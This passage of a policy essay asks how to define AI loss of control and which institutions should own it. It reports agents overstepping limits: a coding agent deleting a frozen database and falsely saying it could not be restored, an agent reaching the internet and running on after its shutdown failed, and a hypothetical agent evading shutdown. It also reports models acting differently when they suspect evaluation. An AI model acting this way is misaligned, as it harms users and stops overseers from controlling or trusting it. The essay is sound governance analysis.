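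These figures also assume that the trials are independent and representative. Testers who run 300 scenarios 100 times each have 30,000 results, but if the outcome depends mainly on the scenario, those results are worth little more than 300 trials, and the bound is closer to one in 100. The trials also have to resemble real use, which is difficult if the model can distinguish the two.

### Models that recognise tests

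AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's pre-release tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also reports the figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had noted in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, so the problem extends beyond one company.

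The 96% is the share of test runs in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. It does not show that the model was convinced, or that it behaved better as a result. To find out, researchers would need to compare its behaviour with and without the suspicion, and to know how often it suspects a test during ordinary work.

Anthropic uses a stricter measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, the level at which the awareness is connected to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no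 estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, an assessor can't correct the test results for the effect.

Such awareness could weaken the evidence from testing. Suppose a model completes 30,000 trials without a failure but suspects a test in 96% of them. If a cautious regulator disregards those runs, 1,200 remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 400. Getting 30,000 unsuspecting runs would take 750,000 trials. This is the pessimistic case, because a model may well behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, but the regulator would need evidence of that before counting the disregarded runs.

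AISI found in its own tests that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but warned that it couldn't rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Developers also use models to build the tests. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug their own evaluation infrastructure.

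Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend, however, that evaluators treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When they recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people.

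Misbehaviour in a test can trigger a duty to investigate, but good behaviour in a test should not be enough to end that duty. Capability tests also need some protection against false positives, because a model that cheats may seem to have an ability it lacks. AISI runs a separate monitor to detect cheating and cautions that the monitor may miss some cases.

### How health officials declare an emergency

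Rules in public health, arms control and banking combine loose definitions with lists, scores and named decision-makers, because nobody could describe the dangers exactly in advance.

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. When a government learns of an unusual health event, its officials work through four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
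- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of its assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. None of the questions sets a numerical threshold, and officials in two countries might disagree about what is "serious". Such disagreement does little damage, because an unnecessary notification takes some of the WHO's time but does not close any borders.

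The WHO's Director-General separately decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", after hearing from an expert committee whose advice is not binding. The regulations define this as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Amendments adopted in 2024, which took effect in September 2025 for the countries that did not reject them, added a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". For this level, a communicable disease must be spreading widely across several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid, coordinated international action. Because the definition includes high risk, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency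 before hospitals are full.

The best-known failure came during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, and in June Médecins Sans Frontières warned that it was out of control. The WHO Director-General declared an emergency on 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. Internal emails that the Associated Press later published show that WHO officials worried in June that a declaration might anger the affected countries.

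A drafter could borrow the two steps but would have to change the four questions. Almost anything a new AI model does is "unusual or unexpected", so the answer to that question would almost always be yes. The duty to notify would have to fall on companies as well as governments, because only one company may know that a model has escaped from a test environment, whereas doctors and laboratories in many places can notice an outbreak. An epidemic also takes weeks to grow, but an agent that copies itself between servers might spread too quickly for a committee to meet in time.

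### How the chemical weapons treaty uses purpose and lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses what lawyers call the general-purpose criterion to ban chemical weapons without banning the chemical industry. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, agriculture or medicine, and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore store the chlorine it needs to treat water, but nobody may put chlorine in a bomb.

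This criterion covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors can't visit every building that contains a toxic substance. The treaty therefore has three lists, called schedules, that determine which chemicals governments must declare, above what quantities, and how strictly inspectors check them. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, while Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene.

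Each government applies the Chemical Weapons Convention to its own companies, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects them. The organisation's member states judge whether a country has broken the rules.

In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents not listed in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's loose definition of a chemical weapon, the general-purpose criterion, already covered it, so the attack was illegal without a new treaty. But inspectors depend on the schedules, and governments had no specific duty to declare such agents until the member states added them to Schedule 1, in a decision of November 2019 that took effect in June 2020.

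The combination would suit AI quite well. A general rule could establish which systems a mandate covers, and an official list of dangerous abilities, easier to amend than the law, could determine which of those systems need routine inspection. Intent doesn't carry over to AI, because a loss of control may happen even when everybody involved had a permitted purpose. A drafter would have to replace purpose with something inspectors can check, such as whether an agent's permissions exceed what its task requires. Quantity doesn't carry over either, because a single copy of a model can become a million.

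### How regulators score dangerous banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, governments wanted the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy to hold more capital. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, created a score to identify them. The score gives equal weight to five categories: size, links to other financial institutions, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. For each indicator in these categories, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a large sample of banks and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 2% of the total on every indicator scores 200.

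Banks that score 130 or more count as globally systemic, and the higher the score, the more extra capital they must hold. A bank that scores 200 needs extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, publishes the list of these banks every year in consultation with the Basel Committee and national authorities. Supervisors may also add a bank that scores below 130 if they judge it to be globally systemic. National authorities enforce the requirements.

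Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list of globally important banks when it collapsed in March 2023. It had seemed too small to matter globally, but officials feared that its failure would cause runs on other banks. Two days after the collapse, the US Treasury Secretary, on the recommendation of the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer, used an exception for systemic risk to protect all the bank's depositors, including those above the insurance limit. American law let officials declare a systemic risk without first changing the score used to compile the list.

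Some banks have also tried to lower their scores by shrinking their balance sheets shortly before the year-end date on which supervisors measured them. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. Regulators who rely on scheduled tests of AI models face a similar problem.

A score like this could show how much a society depends on a particular AI system, for instance by measuring the share of hospitals or payment systems that use it. But it would measure how much damage a failure would do, not how likely a failure is. A new model with no customers would score zero even if it had just escaped from its developer. Banks also have audited accounts and a long record of past bank failures that can be used to calibrate the score, while AI developers have neither for loss of control.

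### Whether a declaration can replace a definition

These cases suggest that a looser definition can work if one body has the authority to declare it met. "Extraordinary event" is no more exact than the Seoul commitments' "severe risk", but once the Director-General has declared an emergency, every health ministry knows there is one, without anyone having to settle the definition first. No official can apply the Seoul term to all the companies.

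The authority needs to belong to someone who can use it without a long negotiation. The chemical weapons treaty lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but no state did so in its first 25 years, partly because a demand is an open accusation. In contrast, when the WHO's experts split nine to six against declaring mpox an emergency in July 2022, the Director-General was able to declare one anyway because the decision didn't require a majority.

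Critics can answer that declarations come late or become political, and the Ebola delay is good evidence for them. The Director-General already had sole power to decide in 2014. An official responsible for AI would face stronger pressures, because a declaration might shut down services that millions of people use and reduce a company's value by billions. The official might also be tempted to declare an emergency to punish a company that had annoyed the government. A false alarm also makes the next declaration harder. After the 2009 influenza pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, critics accused the WHO of exaggerating, and this may have made its officials more cautious about Ebola.

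This objection doesn't defeat the case for a declaring body, but it does show that a bare power to declare is not enough. A mandate can use observable facts to force a decision without dictating what the decision must be. As an illustration, a developer might have to notify the body within 24 hours if the answer to any two of these questions is yes:

- Has an attempt to stop the system failed?
- Has the system reached computers or money that its operator did not authorise it to use?
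- Could the damage exceed the severity floor?
- Could the system affect another country?

The body would then have 48 hours to declare an emergency or publish its reasons for not doing so. This deadline would prevent it from staying silent from June to August, though it could still make the wrong decision. The body would also need the power to take provisional action immediately, since 48 hours may be too long to wait when an agent is moving fast.

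Such a rule would not have helped with the incident Anthropic found in August 2026, because for seven months nobody knew there was anything to report. It also does not suit prevention, where there may be no event to ask about. A body that decides whether a company may train or release a model still needs capability thresholds, even if they are imperfect. Thresholds based on weaker evidence should trigger milder measures.

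Declarations should also expire. The temporary recommendations that accompany a WHO emergency lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. An AI law could set a much shorter period, such as a week, so that officials who want to keep a system switched off have to justify the shutdown again with fresh evidence.

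## Dividing the work when mandates overlap or leave a gap

Declaring an emergency may not settle which institution has to deal with it. Suppose a medical supplier uses an AI agent to manage its orders. After a faulty update, the agent breaks into a rival's network to get stock figures and restarts itself whenever staff shut it down. The country has a cybersecurity agency that handles unauthorised access to computers, a product regulator that handles defective software, and an AI regulator that handles systems their operators cannot stop. Each mandate is clearly defined, and the agent falls under all three. The cybersecurity agency wants to disconnect and wipe the supplier's machines at once, while the product regulator wants to keep the faulty software as evidence.

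### Why precise wording does not end boundary disputes

The three mandates overlap because each concerns a different feature of the event: how the agent got in, what caused the fault, and whether anyone can stop it. Tightening one definition doesn't remove the overlap. Three yes-or-no tests allow eight combinations of answers. In three of them exactly one body is responsible, in four at least two are, and in one nobody is. With five mandates, exactly one body is responsible in only 5 of the 32 combinations, though these counts don't show how often each combination occurs. Overlap is also normal in practice. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites a 2016 count in which the average American law delegated powers to almost three executive agencies.

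The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a deeper reason in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture" and traced it to two human limits. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they also haven't decided what they want in the cases they missed. The park's managers never weighed the children's fun against other visitors' peace, and a longer definition of "vehicle" wouldn't show which they would have chosen.

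The EU Code's definition of loss of control also leaves some cases unsettled. Suppose a hospital can stop an AI system only by cutting the power to its intensive care unit. Whether its staff still have the ability to shut the system down depends on how much harm a shutdown may cause before it stops being a real option, and the definition doesn't set that limit. Hart accepted that officials and courts have to make such choices as cases arise, so a mandate should specify who makes them.

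### When precision pays

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, as in "report within 72 hours". An official or court gives a standard such as "report promptly" its content afterwards, by deciding what was prompt enough. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, because companies must predict the decision and an official or court must then make it.

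A precise rule is therefore worth its extra cost when people use it often. If it costs $2 million more to write than a standard and saves $20,000 per use, it pays for itself after 100 uses. An incident-reporting rule could reach that number quickly, but an emergency power might apply only twice in a decade. Each time a company checks the law before acting should also count as a use, though, so even a rarely used power may be worth defining precisely if every developer has to plan around it.

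*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a law is and when that detail is decided as separate choices. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a very simple rule, so it covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. A more detailed rule could reduce both errors, but it would cost more. A drafter who finds a rule too crude can therefore add detail instead of replacing it with a standard.

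Precise rules are also easier to avoid. Suppose a law defines an escape as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. An agent could leave its weights where they are, open an account with another company that sells access to the same model, and continue running there. Its developer would have no escape to report, and an overworked regulator could decline the case for the same reason. A standard such as "operates beyond its operator's reach" would cover this agent, but people would disagree more about what else it covers. Precise rules work best for common events whose facts are easy to check, and where people gain little by narrowly avoiding the definition.

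### Whether overlap adds safety

Scholars disagree about whether giving two agencies the same task makes failure less likely. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) sets out both views. In its hypothetical example of overlap preventing failure, the regulator of offshore drilling fails to enforce its safety standards, but a Coast Guard inspection finds the dangerous rig. In the opposing view, each agency leaves the work to the other. The paper cites a 2011 article which argues that this is the most common result of duplicated mandates.

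The benefit of overlap depends on how the agencies behave. If one agency misses 20% of dangerous cases, adding a second that works equally well and independently would reduce the share that both miss to 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if each relaxes because the other exists and misses half the cases, together they miss 25%, more than one careful agency would miss alone. Overlap helps in this example only if each agency's miss rate stays below about 45%, the square root of 20%. The agencies also need separate sources of information. If both rely on the same company's incident report, both will miss whatever the company left out.

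*Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) describes a mathematical model by the political scientist Michael Ting that predicts when overlapping jurisdiction between agencies helps and when it hurts. Overlap helps when the agencies' goals differ greatly from the legislature's. When the agencies already share the legislature's goals, they rely on each other's efforts and the results get worse. Overlap can also protect against capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulator, because the industry has to win over two agencies instead of one. A second AI regulator is therefore most useful where lawmakers suspect the first of being too close to the companies.

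Freeman and Rossi count 15 American federal agencies with a role in food safety, and a 2008 review by Congress's auditors found inconsistent oversight and ineffective coordination. Merging agencies doesn't necessarily help. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress combined more than 40 bodies into the Department of Homeland Security, but disputes over drug trafficking cases continued, and the auditors warned that the arrangements could endanger officers.

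This evidence consists mostly of models and case studies, and Freeman and Rossi acknowledge that it is hard to tell good redundancy from bad. It supports overlap in monitoring, where a second agency may notice what the first missed, more than in emergency response, where two agencies may give conflicting orders.

### An exclusive mandate

A drafter can divide the work in four main ways. The simplest is to give one body sole responsibility for every event of a certain kind. If the AI regulator had an exclusive mandate over harmful AI agents, it alone would act in the first hours, and the supplier would receive one set of orders. A court would settle any dispute about whether an event fell within the regulator's mandate.

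American courts have sometimes assumed that only one agency has authority where Congress hadn't clearly said so. In 1991 the Supreme Court had to choose between two agencies' readings of a workplace safety rule, and presumed that Congress had given only one of them the power to interpret it. Gersen sees a possible benefit, since citizens know which agency to blame, but objects that the presumption makes it harder for Congress to use competition between agencies.

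An exclusive mandate fails badly when two bodies claim it. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes how the American energy and futures regulators fought in court over jurisdiction. In one case, the energy regulator fined a trader $30 million for manipulating natural gas futures, and the futures regulator sided with the trader because it considered such trades its own jurisdiction. An appeals court agreed with the futures regulator in 2013, seven years after the trades. That delay is acceptable for a fine but too long for the response to a runaway agent.

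A clear boundary between mandates may still work badly if the thing being regulated crosses it. Barack Obama joked in 2011 that the Interior Department was in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. Salmon swim between the two, and an AI agent can likewise move from a supplier's computers to a bank's within seconds. An exclusive mandate also means that if the responsible body misses an event, nobody else has the authority to step in.

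### A lead body with supporting bodies

Under the second arrangement, one body directs the response and the others keep their powers but use them at its request. If the cybersecurity agency led, it could order the supplier to disconnect its machines and have engineers copy the faulty software before wiping anything, which would satisfy the product regulator. The lead body would settle disputes immediately, and a minister could overrule it later.

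This arrangement fails if the lead body can't make anyone help. Freeman and Rossi describe how much the wording matters. Under the American pesticide law, the environmental agency "may consult" other agencies, which adds little because it could do so anyway. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to consult wildlife officials, and ignoring their advice is so legally risky that the advice can work as a veto. A power line across federal land may need approval from numerous agencies, any of which can block it. In an emergency, a lead body needs a rule that supporting bodies "shall assist" when it asks and can object only afterwards.

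The lead body may also overlook parts of the problem outside its expertise. A cybersecurity agency might close the case once the rival's network is clean, even if the AI agent is still running elsewhere. The mandate should therefore specify when the response ends, for instance once the AI regulator confirms that the operator can stop the agent.

### Concurrent mandates with a duty to refer

In the third arrangement, each body whose definition fits the event is responsible for it and must inform the others. The first to hear of the event must take protective steps. The bodies then agree on who does what, as the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in competition cases, though they have sometimes disagreed. If the bodies can't agree, a named official must decide within a fixed period.

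The typical failure is that each body refers the case to another and considers its work done. A long deadline for replies, such as the AI Office's four months under the EU rules, makes this worse. The mandate would prevent most of this if it stated that a referral does not end the sender's duty until the recipient accepts it in writing. The other danger is conflicting orders. If one agency tells the supplier to wipe its machines and another tells it to preserve them, the supplier will break the law whatever it does, so the mandate must specify which order prevails until the official decides.

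Informal contact can help officials divide the work. Freeman and Rossi mention a group from several American departments that had met regularly over lunch for 25 years to exchange information. Officials who know each other can sort out a case with a phone call, but if nobody calls, a parliament will struggle to show who failed.

### A residual clause

The fourth arrangement names an owner for cases that no other mandate covers, and it can supplement any of the other three. Gersen calls such a gap "underlap" and points out that uncertainty about whether two agencies have authority is closely related to uncertainty about whether neither does. Agencies sometimes deny that they have authority rather than try to expand it. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases. The Food and Drug Administration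 denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco before claiming that power.

If the residual clause covers "events outside every other mandate", someone must first prove that no other mandate applies, which creates the dispute the clause should prevent. A better version would give the residual owner any case that no other body has accepted in writing within, say, six hours. During that time, the body that received the first report would have to take protective steps. The residual owner would then handle the case while a minister or arbiter decided where it belonged.

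This arrangement fails when other bodies use it to get rid of difficult work. Once a residual owner exists, a specialist regulator can read its mandate narrowly at no risk to itself. The residual owner may then receive the strangest and most technical cases while having only generalist staff and a small budget. It needs the right to borrow experts from the bodies that declined a case, and it should publish which bodies declined which cases.

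A lead body backed by a residual clause is probably the safest choice for a fast-moving loss of control. Concurrent mandates suit monitoring better, where the main danger is that everybody misses the signs.

### What the international bodies must do

All four arrangements depend on somebody who can settle a dispute. Governments have courts and ministers for this, but international organisations often have no common superior. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor (2004) studied the rules on who owns seeds and plant genes. These rules were spread across at least five sets of international agreements. They call a set of partly overlapping institutions with no agreed ranking a "regime complex". Governments take an issue to whichever forum suits them best. Negotiators also write "savings clauses", which keep a new agreement from interfering with older ones.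 A savings clause keeps cases out of a mandate, which is roughly the opposite of a residual clause, which brings unclaimed cases in.

A regime complex for AI is beginning to form, but the founding texts of three prominent international bodies do not use the terms "loss of control" or "catastrophic AI risk" and contain no duty to act on either.

| Body | Task in its founding text | Wording closest to loss of control |
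|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | One summary report a year on opportunities, risks and impacts | "risks" |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Up to two days of discussion a year | "robust human oversight" |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Cooperation on research, testing, guidance and inclusion | "potential global risks" |

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created both the panel and the Dialogue. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Its duty to study is met through an annual report, which must be "non-prescriptive" and draw on existing research. It has no duty to raise an alarm between reports. If a model escaped in March and the panel published a sound report in July that didn't mention the escape, the panel would still have met the resolution's requirements.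 Both bodies cover only non-military AI, so a runaway weapons system would be outside their scope.

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) is weaker still. It describes the network as a forum for technical expertise whose members "plan" and "intend" to cooperate, often only "as appropriate". According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network has since completed its first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on how to test models. Good tests would help an owner decide when to act, but nobody in the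 network has to act on a bad result. Some members, notably the European Commission, have powers to act, but these come from domestic law.

This finding doesn't extend to every international body. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. Its duties depend on its founding text. Older bodies may also cover some of the consequences. For example, a chemical attack planned with a model's help would fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the convention doesn't mention AI.

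Pressure for something stronger is growing. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

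Two days after the summit, a UN committee approved a draft resolution affirming the organisation's role in hosting discussions among countries on non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, and the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Only 43% of the countries that took part voted in favour. Governments that can't agree on the UN's role in hosting discussions are unlikely to soon give it the power to stop a model.

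### Define first, or assign first

To assign responsibility for these risks, governments can either agree on a definition and then choose an institution to fit it, or choose an institution first and let it refine a rough definition as cases arise.

The case for defining the risk before choosing its owner is strongest when the owner will have power over other people's property and work. If an official can halt a company's main product, elected lawmakers should set the grounds for doing so, and the company should be able to read them in advance. An owner that writes its own definition might broaden it to gain power or narrow it to avoid trouble, as the greenhouse gas and tobacco cases suggest. A settled definition also lets lawmakers choose an institution with suitable skills, whereas an institution chosen first may define the risk to suit its existing staff.

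Defining a risk before assigning responsibility for it requires lawmakers who know roughly which cases will arise and can agree in reasonable time. In 2024, ministers at the Seoul summit planned to set shared thresholds for severe risk, but the next two summits produced none. A government that defines the risk first therefore needs a deadline for the definition, a body responsible for the risk until then, and a date for revising the definition.

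Supporters of assigning responsibility first reply that nobody can write a good definition without experience of cases, and only an institution with the job will collect that experience. Raustiala and Victor give this view some support, since they expected governments facing complicated, overlapping rules to adopt broad wording, work out solutions in practice, and later change the formal rules to match what had worked. But the change they describe in the ownership of plant genes took decades, and governments may not have that long with AI.

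Assigning responsibility before settling the definition can also produce an institution with a title and no obligations. To work, the institution needs a rough definition with some undisputed cases, such as an agent that has copied itself to other companies' servers and that its operator can't stop. It also needs access to companies' information, a budget, and a duty to act on those undisputed cases from the first day. It should publish each case it accepts or declines, with reasons, and an outside body should review the definition at least once a year.

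Courts can limit how far an agency may refine the definition of a risk it is responsible for. American judges used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. A judge might therefore reject an agency's definition of "loss of control" unless Congress expressly gave the agency the power to define the term.

The two positions conflict less if lawmakers apply them to different powers. An institution can start monitoring, investigating and coordinating under a rough definition, and record the cases lawmakers need to write a better one. Powers to recall a model or take over a company should wait for that better definition. Short emergency halts are the hardest to decide on, since officials may need them before the better definition is ready. A reasonable compromise is to allow them from the start, but only in undisputed cases.

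## Testing the definitions on six cases

Whether a case is disputed depends on the definition, and the easiest way to check a definition is to apply it to particular events. Three of the six cases below happened in 2025 or 2026. The other three are hypothetical, and "suppose" marks invented facts.

### The cases

*The deleted database.* In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had frozen the code and told the agent to change nothing. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then produced a message stating that he could not restore the data, but he was able to.

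*The research model.* On 20 September 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent on an information-search task. The agent was not supposed to have internet access, but it found a way to send queries to a public chatbot (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. An automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Its later account of its precautions, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers containment during research as well as safeguards after release.

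*The cyberattack campaign.* Anthropic announced in November 2025 that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations that September. The attackers pretended to be a security firm testing defences, and they broke into a few of the targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The company spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

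*The released agent.* Suppose somebody downloads an AI model, gives it a cryptocurrency wallet and tells it to keep itself running. The agent does small programming jobs for money, rents servers with the proceeds and moves to another hosting company whenever one closes its account. The person who released it kept no way of recalling it. After three months it has hurt nobody, but attempts to stop it have failed. Its developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to train the model, which is now six months behind the best ones. That lag is normal, since Casper and Mindermann put downloadable models three to 12 months behind the best models.

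*The lock-out.* In the scenario from Somani and colleagues at RAND, an AI system locks administrators out of infrastructure and responders remove it slowly. Suppose the system is a security tool at a port and several hospitals, and runs on one of the most advanced models. Engineers know from the first hour that they can remove it by rebuilding every machine from clean backups, but the work takes six weeks. Twelve patients die because their treatment comes too late, and lost trade costs $3 billion.

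*The gradual handover.* *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces both, institutions can drift away from what people want even if no AI system escapes or attacks anyone. Suppose ministries, banks and courts hand over one kind of decision after another for 15 years, and each handover makes sense by itself.

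### How the five texts classify them

The five texts use different key terms, so a case counts as covered by a text if it falls under the term that would require an owner to act. That term is "severe risk" in the Seoul commitments, the four compulsory systemic risks in the EU Code, "loss of control" in the Report and the Singapore Consensus, and "critical safety incident" in SB 53. The test treats every text as binding and in force, although only SB 53 is binding law.

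| Case | Seoul commitments | EU Code | Report | Singapore Consensus | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Research model | Arguable | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable |
| Cyberattack campaign | Arguable | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Released agent | Arguable | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
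| Lock-out | Arguable | Covered | Arguable | Not covered | Covered |
| Gradual handover | Not covered | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Not covered |

The EU Code covers the cyberattack campaign as cyber offence, not as loss of control. Neither scientific text counts it as loss of control, because the attackers directed the model throughout. SB 53 leaves it out because nobody reported any injuries, or damage close to $1 billion.

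The released agent comes closest to what most people would call loss of control, but SB 53 excludes it on two grounds. The agent has injured nobody, and the California law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so its rules cover this model. They require the model's developer, not the person who released the agent, to assess such a risk in advance. Under the scientific definitions, it does not matter that the release was deliberate. In the 2025 edition of the Report, Bengio expressly allowed for systems that undermine control because people "intentionally designed" them to.

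### The words behind the arguable entries

All four arguable entries in the Seoul column are arguable because of the word "severe". The lock-out is the clearest example, because OpenAI's two frameworks lead to opposite results. Its twelve deaths and $3 billion in losses fall far short of severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*, but the losses exceed the $1 billion threshold in the company's compliance document.

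The commitments don't specify whether a company should judge "severe" by what happened or by what could happen next, which leaves the cyberattack campaign and the research model case unclear. A few break-ins are a modest harm by national standards, but people who can automate attacks on 30 organisations can try to attack 3,000. The research model only sent some queries to a chatbot, but a more capable model that got through the same gap might do much worse.

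It is also unclear whether the Seoul text covers the released agent, because the text applies only to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A model six months behind the leader does not match it, but might still count among "the most advanced models" if that phrase means the best 20 rather than the best two.

Two entries depend on the word "reliably" in the EU Code's definition. Stix and colleagues note that the definition, read alone, covers the deleted database, since Lemkin could not reliably direct the agent. By the same reasoning, it covers a model that cheats to get a high score on a test. The database entry is only arguable because a systemic risk under the AI Act must have a significant impact on the EU market, and the deletion of a single database does not.

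The research model is harder to dismiss. OpenAI stopped it, so people could still shut it down, but the automatic shutdown failed when it was needed, which suggests that their control was not reliable. OpenAI could also argue that the Code does not apply. The AI Act excludes research models until they reach the market, except for some internal uses, and an agent under test may be neither on the market nor in one of those uses.

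SB 53 covers the research model's case only if the model deceived its developer. Kahn describes an agent that found an opening and used it, and doesn't mention any attempt to hide what it was doing. The law probably doesn't cover this, because a person who walks through a door someone forgot to lock hasn't deceived anybody. A prosecutor might still argue that sending traffic by a route meant for something else is a deceptive technique.

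The Report's entry for the lock-out is doubtful because the Report words its definition in two ways. The glossary's version excludes the case, since the engineers had a clear path to regaining control from the first hour. The chapter's version requires regaining control to be "extremely costly" or impossible, and it is unclear whether $3 billion qualifies, because that sum is ruinous for a port but small for a large national economy. The Consensus has only the "clear path" wording, so it clearly excludes the case.

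The last three doubtful entries concern the gradual handover. Under the EU Code, the answer depends on whether people have lost the "ability" to shut down "a model". Each ministry can still switch off its own system, but doing so may be impractical if it has dismissed everyone who used to do the work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the wording of the Report's chapter and classes gradual disempowerment as accidental loss of control, because people may become unable to agree to turn the systems off. The Report itself, however, discusses similar scenarios under human autonomy, and every system in this case is under somebody's control. The Consensus lists gradual influence among its routes to loss of control, but its definition raises the same difficulty.

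The Seoul text avoids this problem because its thresholds apply to risks that "a model or system" poses, and no single model poses this risk. In AGORA's copy, the companies also promise to prioritise research on "societal risks", but that promise includes no threshold and no duty to stop.

### Counting the disagreements

No case falls under all five texts. In three of the six cases (the cyberattack campaign, the released agent and the lock-out), at least one text clearly covers the event and at least one clearly excludes it, so the disagreement would remain however the doubtful words were read. No text clearly covers any of the other three cases, so all five would exclude them if officials resolved every doubtful entry as a no.

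Of the 30 entries, six are "covered", 13 are "not covered" and 11 are "arguable". None of the six events is "not covered" under the EU Code, so a company that followed the Code could not rule out responsibility for any of them. A company that followed the Seoul text could not be sure it was responsible for any of them, because that text has no "covered" entries.

All six cases sit near a boundary, because easy cases would not have tested the wording. The three disagreements therefore don't show how often real events would end in a dispute. If 950 of every 1,000 events that reached an agency resembled the deleted database, officials would agree about most of them within minutes. Nobody has kept the records needed to estimate the real proportion.

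The entries for the hypothetical cases also depend on the invented facts. If no patients had died, SB 53 would not have covered the lock-out, because $3 billion of lost trade is probably not damage to property. If the engineers had spent the first week without a method, the Consensus would have covered that week but not the next five.

### An example of a mandate clause

The following clause is only an illustration, combining suggestions from earlier sections. The agency it names is imaginary, and no legislature has considered the text. An event is a "loss of control" if it meets paragraphs 1 to 3.

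1. Event: an AI system acts outside the limits that its operator set, or acts without an operator. The cause does not matter.
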